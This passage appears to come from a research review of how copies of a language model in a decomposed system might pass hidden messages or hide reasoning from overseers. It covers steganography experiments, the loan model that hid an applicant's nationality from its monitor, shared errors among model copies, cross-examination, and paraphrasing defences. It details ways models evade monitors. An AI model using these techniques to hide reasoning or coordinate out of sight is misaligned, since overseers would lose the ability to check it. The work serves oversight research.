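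Farquhar and colleagues also report an experiment in which coordination didn't last. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with its own price limit. An agent that won below its limit kept the difference, so both would have earned more by letting the one with the higher limit win at a low price. During training, the agents tried several ways to share their limits, including stating them outright and signalling them through the size of an opening bid. These attempts brought higher rewards, but the agents eventually went back to ordinary bidding. The researchers blame the training setup, which was more complicated because both agents were learning at once and the episodes were long.

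Later work doesn't show how the loan result would change with a stronger model. The Qwen experiment used a small model and rewarded it directly for using the channel. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced another experiment from Farquhar and colleagues' study, in which an agent on a small grid learns to block a camera so that it can score twice. That agent writes no text, so the experiment can't show whether a newer language model would hide information in a summary.

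The best evidence from larger models comes from a different task, in which Schulz and colleagues gave models a way to encode intermediate results in unrelated text and rewarded only the final answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did no better than chance, but the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was always right by the 30th training step and had also learned to encode every intermediate result correctly. This suggests that rewarding the final answer may be enough for a large model to adopt a code. However, the experimenters had supplied this code, whereas the loan model found its own signal.

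### Rewarding each step separately

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is to stop the final reward from shaping the earlier steps. They call it MONA, for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a step to maximise its own reward plus all the rewards expected later:

r₁ + (r₂ + r₃ + … )

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval of the step, a₁:

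r₁ + a₁

The optimisation is myopic because a step gains nothing from what happens afterwards, but the overseer still considers whether the step seems likely to help later when deciding whether to approve it. This is much like a manager paying a clerk for summaries that look useful rather than for loans that turn out well.

In the loan experiment, this meant that the summary's reward depended only on the monitor's score, and the decision had a separate reward. The monitor and the correct decisions stayed the same, so the only change was in how rewards were assigned.

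| What rewarded the summary | Did swapping nationality affect the decision reward? |
|---|---|
| The monitor and the later decision | Yes, a large drop |
| The monitor only (MONA) | Very little |
| How an untrained reader decided from the summary | Yes |

With MONA, the decision reward reached about 0.4, the most possible without information about nationality. Training still rewarded the second step for finding traces of nationality in the summary, but it didn't reward the first step for putting them there. MONA's main attraction is therefore that it doesn't depend on the monitor recognising a hidden signal. A developer who instead keeps improving the monitor and training against it may only teach the model to use signals that the monitor misses.

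For the last row of the table, the experimenters computed approval in a way that seemed sensible. They gave each summary to an untrained model, let it decide on the loan, and rewarded the summary if the decision was correct. The training was still myopic, and the trained model could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to influence the untrained model through tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. The overseer had in effect put the final reward back into the score for the summary.

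Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that an overseer judge how useful a step looks without observing its result. This is harder to guarantee when the overseer asks someone else for a prediction. In their example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hints at nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing the reason for their forecast.

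### What separate rewards cost

A model trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would not reduce performance, and in their grid experiment even quite inaccurate approval worked if they let the agent look somewhat further ahead. But this also made the agent more likely to learn the trick with the camera.

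In a decomposition system, a developer could reward the decomposer for sub-questions that an overseer considers useful, the sub-answerer for accurate replies, and only the recomposer for the final answer. The decomposer would then gain nothing by slipping the user's hint into "How early was Paramore formed?" But it would also stop learning which odd-looking sub-questions reliably lead to better answers, unless the overseer could see why they do.

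MONA removes the reward for making a leaked hint more useful to later steps. It doesn't prevent a model from leaking a hint by habit, or from pursuing a goal it acquired in other training. It also doesn't protect against flaws within a single step, and the overseer might still approve of a slanted question because it looks helpful.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and advise developers to try better monitoring first. But they also conclude that developers who train against something like a monitor shouldn't let the final reward reach every step unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. In the run with the reversed reward, the model hid the applicant's nationality even though the monitor's score encouraged it to be open. This suggests that developers can't assume a system is free of encoded reasoning just because its training never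 penalised the model for what it wrote.

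## Can isolated copies of a model agree without exchanging a message?

An overseer who doubts that Paramore formed in 2004 could ask three isolated copies of the model the same sub-question. If all three reply "2004", the date looks well supported, but copies with the same weights are prone to making the same mistake. They can do so without exchanging a message, so there may be no hidden channel to find or close.

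### Agreement where no answer is right

Schelling's focal points work only if both people find the same options striking. Two people who can't talk to each other and must name the same number from 1 to 100 would match 1% of the time if they chose at random. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* tests whether language models have focal points too. It uses 28 questions that economists had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players either just pick an option, guess what a partner will pick, or try to match a partner who is also trying to match them. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen players match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect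 agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

The experimenters tested more than 20 models and ran each question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The table compares people with three versions of Llama and two of Qwen, each of which has 70 or 72 billion parameters.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
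| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The "pick" results matter most here because a sub-answerer normally has no reason to match anyone. People who were just picking matched only slightly more often than chance, while the models matched about twice as often as chance. On a five-option question, a score of 2.21 means two runs match 44% of the time, compared with 24% for a score of 1.20.

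Identical copies would probably match even more often. Each model column pools several versions, and two runs of one version match, on average, at least as often as two runs drawn from the pool. The experimenters also shuffled the options, and the models often chose based on the order.

The models did worse when the obvious choice depended on culture. When people trying to match were offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever came first in the list. When the options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when nobody had asked them to match. In Nottingham, people clearly outscored the seven main models pooled together whenever the task required anticipating a partner. More reasoning didn't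 help OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the larger one often chose the first option even after long deliberation. When told to answer as someone from the city, the models did as well as people or better.

These failures give an overseer little protection. Three copies that always take the first option will agree if they all see the same list in the same order. An overseer who asks copies to choose between two conflicting band biographies should therefore vary the order of the biographies from copy to copy.

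The same study paired gpt-oss with recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Each player assigns every disc on a board to one player or the other. If the two assignments of a disc match, the chosen player gets its value; otherwise, both players lose a fifth of it. The mixed pairs earned about 61 points between them, and pairs of people earned about 51. So models share some focal points with people as well as with each other.

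### How often models make the same mistake

Most sub-questions do have a right answer, and for these the more common problem is shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "independent". Small models made rough numerical estimates, many times per question. Each estimate's error is the model's average error on that question plus random variation between runs. The random parts were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.010 to 0.032), as expected for separate runs. But the average error was usually much larger than the random part, and every run shared it.

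Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent answers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. Every answer counts in full if ρ is 0, and all of them together count as one if ρ is 1. For a typical small model, 30 estimates were worth between 1.1 and 1.3 independent ones, depending on the setting. Thirty estimates from different models were worth only 1.65. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which limits how much independent evidence more answers can add, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out for panels of AI judges.

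Rough estimates may be an extreme case, because a model's guesses can be consistently too high or too low. But models also share errors when they choose among fixed answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine different models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

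If two models give different wrong answers to the same question, the disagreement would at least alert an overseer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer instead, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since two models that both gave the true answer would then count as sharing an error.

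Coming from the same company raised this agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. But using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions just because both are usually right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

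κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Independent models have a similarity score of 0. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The scores rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. They note that they tested only multiple-choice questions, and free-text answers might give different results.

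Shared errors also weaken a check by a second model. Goel and colleagues had models mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy.

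These leaderboard models are now old, but the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

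### What three matching answers are worth

Suppose an overseer asks three isolated copies the same yes/no sub-question, and each copy is wrong 20% of the time. All three are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases if their errors are fully shared.

For a case in between, suppose that half of each copy's errors come from a common cause, such as a false claim in the training data. The common cause makes all three copies wrong in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each copy independently errs one time in nine, which brings its total error rate back to 20%. The probability that all three are wrong is then

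0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10%, more than twelve times the figure for independent errors.

| Errors | All three wrong | All three right | Chance the answer is right if all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 51.2% | 98.5% |
| Half from a common cause | 10.1% | 63.2% | 86.2% |
| Fully shared | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Suppose a single answer is right 80% of the time. Agreement among three copies would remove most of the 20% chance of error if their errors were independent, but less than a third of it if half the errors came from a common cause. Even a majority vote of a thousand copies would be wrong whenever the common cause applied, which is 10% of the time.

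The middle case corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, close to the 0.39 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found between different models. Copies of one model probably share more errors than different models do, so 86% may be too high for them.

Isolation does remove some shared causes of agreement, such as the user's hint, which could have swayed all three copies if they had seen it. A slanted sub-question sent to all three can still sway them.

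Agreement between isolated copies is therefore good evidence that an answer isn't a random error, but much weaker evidence that it is true. An overseer needs questions with known answers to measure how strong this evidence is for a particular system. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. It then uses the fitted model to choose how many votes a panel should require when accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one are not equally harmful.

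Disagreement between copies is easier to interpret than agreement. If two copies give different years for the same event, at least one is wrong, however much they have in common.

### Provers who cannot talk to each other

A checker who can choose the questions can learn much more from disagreement. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) studied a verifier with limited computing power who must decide whether a statement is true. Two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince the verifier that it is, and they may be lying. They can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questions start, neither can send the other a message or see the other's conversation. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and are being questioned in separate rooms. The proof system must accept a true statement at least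 two-thirds of the time and, whatever strategy the provers use, accept a false one less than a third of the time.

Map colouring is a simple example of such a check. The provers claim that they can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks the first prover for the colour of the country on one side. It then asks the second prover either about the same country, in which case the answers must match, or about the neighbour, in which case they must differ. A lone prover who heard both questions could always invent two colours that passed. Separated provers don't know each other's question, so in effect each needs a complete colouring in advance. If no valid colouring exists, every strategy fails for at least one pair of questions. For a map with 20 borders, the verifier then has at least a 1 in 80 chance of catching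 the provers in each round, and an over 99% chance of catching them within 500 rounds.

Ben-Or and colleagues used separation in a cryptographic protocol where one prover commits to a hidden bit and the other reveals it later. The verifier sends a random bit to the first prover only. Because the second prover doesn't know that bit, an attempt to reveal a different value from the one committed succeeds at most half the time, and n repetitions reduce the chance to 1 in 2ⁿ. The provers can use this protocol to convince the verifier of any statement in a large class, called NP, without revealing anything else. Earlier methods relied on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard.

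Copies of a language model partly fit this setting. Their shared weights are like a strategy agreed in advance, and because the result holds for every such strategy, shared priors alone don't defeat the verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues also note that, for deciding whether a statement is true, one can treat the provers as a single source with no memory that receives the relevant history with each query. A system that calls a model in separate contexts works in much the same way.

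Isolated copies of a model aren't asked the kind of questions that catch false claims in the map example. There, a false claim guarantees that some pair of answers will clash, and the verifier draws questions at random so that the provers can't anticipate them. Neither safeguard applies to "When was Paramore formed?" If every copy believes that the band formed in 2005, their answers will be consistent and wrong. In a decomposition system, the decomposer, which may be another copy of the model under examination, writes the questions. It can pass information to the sub-answerers through the wording, so they aren't fully isolated.

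The theorem also assumes a precisely stated claim and provers who can work out anything they need. Two colours either match or they don't, but two honest sub-answerers might describe the same event differently or make unrelated mistakes. An overseer who treated every mismatch as a sign of deception would reject many honest answers.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

A research group at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano used a similar check in debates, where two debaters argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In the group's 2019 experiments with human debaters, the dishonest debater often escaped by using a word in two senses.

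In one of their examples, a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three primes lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, but both counts include 5. If the opponent challenges the second count, the debater says that "between" includes both ends. If the opponent instead objects that the counts overlap, the debater can say that "between" doesn't include both ends. A judge can easily lose track of such shifts when the arguments are long and the concepts unfamiliar.

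Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy must answer without knowing which part of the argument is under attack. If it says "more than 5 and at most 10", the second count is wrong, because only 7 qualifies. If different copies give different definitions, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In an idealised model of debate, cross-examination extends the questions a judge can settle from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. Adding a second prover to an interactive proof has the same effect.

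The argument works only if the opponent can predict the debater's answers and find the flaw. The group reasoned that the debaters would know the same things because they would be copies of each other. A commenter objected that two copies might work on different parts of a problem and end up knowing different things. The group itself worried that a debater might give evasive answers, that training might be unstable, and that an argument might be too long for either side to find the error.

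An overseer could question a sub-answerer in the same way. Suppose the sub-answerer asked "How early was Paramore formed?" gives the year some of the members first played together, while the one asked about The Shins gives the year the band took its name. The overseer can return to each sub-answerer's saved context and ask what "formed" means there, without mentioning the comparison. The two replies would show that the dates refer to different kinds of events. But if the model has learned the wrong year for Paramore, every copy will repeat it, and cross-examination will not reveal the error.

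## Can a sub-answer conceal reasoning as well as a message?

When a sub-answer is a page long, the overseer checks its reasoning as well as its conclusion. Suppose a sub-answerer is asked whether a bridge inspection was careless, and writes a page about the inspector's notes, the weather and how long he spent on site. With steganographic messaging alone, the sub-answerer could use its choice of words to pass the recomposer a short message, such as a hint it picked up from a slanted sub-question.

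The model could also use the page to hide reasoning. While it appears to weigh the inspector's notes, it could be using the text as a scratchpad to work out something else, such as which verdict would most likely get the inspector dismissed. This would be steganographic reasoning, and if models could do it easily, an overseer would learn little from reading a sub-answer's steps.

### Hiding a calculation in an ordinary answer

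Schulz and colleagues measured how hard each behaviour is for models to learn. In their main test, a model answers an ordinary question, such as a short maths problem, while carrying out an unrelated calculation. It records each intermediate result of that calculation in the text of its answer, following a fixed rule. One hidden calculation tracked whether a running total was odd or even. Another was a shell game, in which the model tracked a ball under one of five cups as the cups swapped places. The experimenters switched off the model's private chain of thought, so it could write only in the answer.

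Two simpler versions test parts of the skill separately. For messaging, the prompt supplied the values and the model only had to hide them. For encoded reasoning, the model did the calculation but recorded it in openly meaningless words, and didn't have to write an ordinary answer around them. In most runs where the model had something to hide, GPT-5-mini, which didn't know the rule, rated the answers from 1 to 10 on how much they seemed to contain something that didn't belong.

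The first two rows of the table come from reinforcement learning on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They give the share of intermediate values recorded correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The last row gives the number of training steps six models needed to reach 95% by copying correct examples.

| | Encoded reasoning | Steganographic messaging | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, rule supplied | Nearly perfect almost at once | Nearly perfect within about 100 steps | 69% at step 760 |
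| Reinforcement learning, model invents the rule | 98% within 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps | 54% to 59% from step 100 to step 280 |
| Supervised training | Up to 200 steps | 300 to 2,100 steps | 900 to 10,200 steps, or not learned |

The 69% is weak evidence of partial success because each answer had only five values to record. The trained model got the first one right and did little better than guessing from the third onwards. A model that always got two of the five right and guessed the rest would score 70%. Schulz and colleagues think that in such cases the model works out the first few values silently and then writes them down, which is messaging rather than concealed reasoning.

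Supervised training removes one obstacle, because the model doesn't have to stumble on the behaviour before training can reward it. But the models learned steganographic reasoning in only six of the 11 combinations of model and task, and learning it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning messaging. Two of the five failures are weak evidence, because the experimenters stopped those runs after about twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

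The slowest success, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 20 times, also came abruptly. The model first recorded a complete sequence correctly at step 4,300, and it still got fewer than 10% right until about step 9,500. About 900 steps later, it got more than 90% right, so a developer who tested it at step 9,000 would have had little warning of this jump.

Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is difficult because the model must do so much in one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces each token. In that pass, it has to read the last hidden value, update it, hide the new one and continue the ordinary answer. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work. They didn't design the experiments to test this explanation, but it fits the one task on which models learned steganographic reasoning quickly.

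### A task full of arbitrary choices

In that task, the model tries many random combinations of items to find a valuable set that stays within a weight limit. The particular combinations it tries don't matter, so it can let the hidden results guide its choices without making the visible answer worse.

GPT-5.5, given only instructions and examples, kept a hidden record through 24 steps without an error in the record. Its final answer to the hidden calculation was right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer with no written steps. The other eight models that Schulz and colleagues tried couldn't maintain the record. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned a nine-step version within about twenty training steps, using reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct value.

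The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which adopted the supplied code when only the final answer earned a reward, hid its reasoning less well. The monitor gave its answers an average suspicion score of 5.2, but Schulz and colleagues count an answer as covert only if it scores 3 or below. The score was still falling when they stopped the run, so the model might have hidden its reasoning better with more training.

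Many sub-answers contain choices of this kind. A sub-answerer might list the records it searched or make up ten test cases for a program. Schulz and colleagues give variable names in code as an example and think monitors should pay particular attention to such places. An overseer can reduce this freedom by asking for the two strongest pieces of evidence instead of any ten.

### Checking that the hidden text does any work

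A correct hidden record doesn't prove that the model reasoned with it, because the model might do the calculation silently and then write a matching record that it never uses. Schulz and colleagues therefore asked the models to do the same calculation with no written steps. On a ten-step odd-or-even count, GPT-5.5 got 45 of 50 right this way, so a right answer at that length is almost no evidence that it used hidden text. On the 24-step version it did no better than guessing, which makes the rise to 92% convincing evidence that it used the hidden text.

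They also changed one value in the record and let the model continue, much as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with visible reasoning. If the later values follow the error, the model is reading its own record. In the two packing runs that used reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of later values followed the error.

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, trained to keep a running total in ordinary maths answers, the effect of an error depended on its position. An error in the first value affected only 2.5% of later values, compared with 45% for an error in the fourth and between 80% and 95% for errors after that. The model could evidently recompute three or four steps silently but needed the text for more. Nemotron-3-Super learned the same task from the same kind of examples, but its later values returned to the correct ones more often (43%) than they followed the error (28%). Models that produce equally good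 records may therefore depend on them to different degrees. Altered records also never appeared in the models' training, which could affect how they respond to them.

### What other experiments measured

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models, but only on hiding messages. Each model had to hide a regular sequence of numbers in its answer to an everyday question, such as when to drink coffee. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding eight single-digit numbers without an error in every trial, though oddly it managed four in only 77% of trials. A monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed about 1% of Opus's single-digit messages. Every model almost always made at least one error on sequences of 16 or more digits.

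Karpov tested five models' steganographic reasoning on arithmetic, equations and mazes. He picked problems that each model could solve with written steps but not without them. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 dots. The success rate was 11% or less for every combination of model and problem type, and zero for most.

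On problems where exactly one of the two methods worked, Opus 4.6 succeeded 128 times with dots and never with hidden reasoning. That is a very large benefit from dots on problems chosen because the model failed them without written steps, so some of those successes may have another explanation. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 14 times with dots and 11 with hidden reasoning. Some models also refused the task or ignored the instruction to hide their work, so the low success rates partly reflect unwillingness. Karpov used only prompts. Schulz and colleagues' supervised runs show that training on thousands of examples can sometimes teach a model to do what it can't do when prompted.

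According to Schulz and colleagues, the earlier study *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) found that frontier models could hide messages and reported a small sign of steganographic reasoning. GPT-4.5 followed a short series of moves correctly about 75.6% of the time when told to hide its steps in the text, compared with 72.1% otherwise.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. The instructions for hiding the steps also explained the hidden task more fully than the ordinary prompt did. When the researchers added that explanation to the ordinary prompt, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 points without hiding anything. Two models still gained more from trying to hide their steps (3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up), but their text contained the intermediate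 results no more often than expected by chance. Schulz and colleagues' best guess is that trying to hide the steps makes a model work through the moves one at a time, even though it never uses the hidden record.

Encoded reasoning has been documented for longer. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to track a coin through a series of flips and penalized it for naming the two sides. In one of the three main runs, the model learned to replace the penalized words with arbitrary stand-ins and answered 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers started its reasoning with a fixed stand-in, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was relying on the coded words. In another task, a model trained not to use certain characters'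 names also replaced names that had never been penalized.

Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic because it got past their monitor, which searched only for banned words. It fits Schulz and colleagues' definition of encoded reasoning. A person would probably notice a coin problem worked out in odd letters, and might well be able to follow it.

### When the answer needs no written steps

If a sub-question is easy, a model may choose its answer without writing out how, and the reasons it does write may not have affected that choice, even when it has nothing to hide. Decomposition makes this more likely because it is meant to produce easy questions. For example, a model that writes a paragraph on how it dated Paramore's first line-up may have just remembered the year 2004.

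*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites several studies in which the early stages of a chain of thought predicted the final answer. This doesn't prove that the later steps had no effect, since different steps might have changed the answer. Testing what a model can do without written steps gives clearer evidence.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) ran such tests on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. For example, the models had to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died, add two elements' atomic numbers, or give the last letter in the name of an Indian state's capital. They had to answer either at once or after filler, a run of dots, numbers or letters placed between the question and the answer.

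| Type of question | DeepSeek V3, at once | DeepSeek V3, with filler | Kimi K2, at once | Kimi K2, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number | 54% | 72% | not reported | not reported |
| The sum of two facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| A letter in a name the model must recall | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| A chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

Filler adds no information, but it gives the network more positions at which to process the question. With 25 dots before the answer, DeepSeek V3's internal states at the dots contained the intermediate values in a chain of equations. In a test on the Mozart type of question, the experimenters copied the internal states at the dots from one question into another. The model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time, so it was using the information in those states.

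An overseer can't learn anything from the dots in a transcript. But Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the model's internal states 82% to 94% of the time, using a method that needed no training and no answer key. For a closed commercial model, only the developer has access to those states.

Ordinary prose may not work as filler. In one of Schulz and colleagues' control runs, Qwen3-235B had to follow 12 moves silently and report the result. It was right 48.6% of the time when it first wrote a full answer to an unrelated question and 49.9% of the time otherwise. Guessing would give 50%. This was one model on one task, so a long, plausible explanation could still give another model useful processing time.

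Newer models can probably do more without written steps than DeepSeek V3, from 2024, and Kimi K2, from 2025. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, immediately answered 39% of the two-fact sums correctly, compared with 27% for Kimi K2. Brauer and colleagues also cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that combine three facts.

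Silent reasoning also works only in some cases. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned invented facts could combine one of them with a real fact but failed to combine two invented ones. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models may know both facts and still fail if the second step lies outside what their training covered. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model can silently answer all two-step questions or none of them.

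### A limit on silent reasoning

The structure of current models also limits how long a chain of dependent steps they can carry out without writing. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a system can perform between one readable piece of text and the next. Each operation in the chain has to wait for the one before it. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate that the depth is at most

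11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so a longer text allows the model to do more things side by side but hardly lengthens the chain.

The limit is only partly reassuring. Nobody knows how many of these operations a model spends on one recognisable step of reasoning, and the model may never come near the ceiling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat every token as readable. If a model could hide reasoning in its text, the text would no longer interrupt the chain, and the depth would grow with everything the model wrote. A memory that stores unreadable internal states would remove the limit, because the model could build up its contents over any number of earlier steps. Giving isolated sub-answerers a shared memory of that kind would therefore remove this protection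 as well as their isolation.

### What follows for separate checking

If a sub-question needs a long calculation, and the sub-answer contains one that passes the overseer's check, the model probably didn't hide a second long calculation about something else in the same text. Steganographic reasoning on that scale seems too hard, except where the text is full of arbitrary choices. This difficulty does little to prevent short hidden messages between sub-answers. Passing on a user's yes-or-no hint takes one bit, models learned to hide several values in about a hundred training steps, and some can signal to a copy of themselves with no training.

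This is an inference from experiments on other tasks. Schulz and colleagues, Karpov, and Skaf and colleagues all kept the hidden calculation within one context rather than spreading it across several isolated ones. In the runs where a model invented its own rule, a fresh copy of the model read the result, but the experimenters gave that copy the rule, so it only had to decode.

Spreading a calculation across sub-answers could make it easier to conceal. A model that can do three steps without writing them down could do them in one sub-answer and hide only the result in its text, leaving the next sub-answerer to do three more. Eight sub-answers would then cover 24 steps, and none would have to contain hidden intermediate steps. Filler dots wouldn't help pass the results on, because the intermediate values are in the model's internal states and a fresh context receives only text.

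On the other hand, an isolated sub-answerer isn't told that there is a hidden calculation to continue. The decomposer would have to secretly pass it the instructions as well as the running result, which would take far more than one bit. Training could remove this obstacle by teaching every copy the same task and code in advance. Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on small and mid-sized models and tested frontier models only with prompts, so their results don't show how quickly a frontier model would learn to conceal its reasoning under the same pressure.

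## Can rewriting or restricting the text close a hidden channel?

Context isolation controls what a sub-answerer sees, but the steps still have to exchange text, and models can fairly easily learn to hide a short message in it. A designer can narrow this channel by having another model rewrite the text, limiting the forms the text can take, or changing which model reads it and what else that model sees.

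### Rewriting by a second model

Much of the case for rewriting goes back to *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), which first showed that a model could benefit from hiding a step of its reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to answer political questions the way the user would like. The user didn't state his politics, but he gave his year of birth and said whether he had liked the president elected when he was a certain age. To infer his views, the model had to add that age to his year of birth and recall who won that year's election.

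Roger and Greenblatt trained some models to answer immediately and others to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election year. The models that answered immediately agreed with the user 54% of the time, and those that began with a coded sentence agreed 80% of the time. A model that began with one of the same sentences chosen at random did no better than one that answered immediately, so the improvement came from the year encoded in the sentence. Roger and Greenblatt had supplied the code linking sentences to years, and in two of the six training runs the model didn't learn to use it accurately.

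They built six schemes for hiding a random string of bits in a model's answers, and tested rewriting on those instead of on these models. They expected the schemes to hide more than a model of the time could by itself. GPT-4 wrote the answers in most of the tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased each answer, and a decoder then tried to recover the string. They deliberately used the weaker model to paraphrase, because a model that can read a hidden message might also pass it on.

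Roger and Greenblatt estimated how many hidden bits got through as

C = n − f log₂ (1 / f) − (1 − f) log₂ ((2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f))

where n is the length of the string in bits and f is the share of strings the decoder recovers without an error. If it recovers half of all four-bit strings, C is about 1 bit. If it recovers one in sixteen, as it would by guessing, C is 0. The formula treats a string with any error as completely lost, so it understates what gets through.

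Before paraphrasing, some encoding schemes hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, the schemes almost always got fewer than 2 bits per answer through (about 3 bits per kilobyte of text), and only those that damaged the answers most got more than 1 bit through. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that such a low capacity would make encoded reasoning mostly useless.

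That may be right for a long hidden calculation, but a user's yes/no hint needs only one bit, which would fit into about 55 words at 3 bits per kilobyte. A companion post, *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, proposes having a weaker, trusted model paraphrase text before other copies of a powerful model see it. The post also acknowledges that one bit may suffice for AI systems to coordinate on a single drastic act, in which case a low limit on hidden bits would not be enough.

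At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost and made users wait about 50% longer. The paraphrased answers kept almost all of GPT-4's quality advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo on maths problems, but quality fell by 8% on everyday requests.

One version of the paraphraser also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it. In a decomposition system, a paraphraser of sub-answers can judge relevance from the sub-question alone, but a paraphraser of sub-questions would need the parent question. The user's hint could then influence the rewriting too, unless the designer removed it first.

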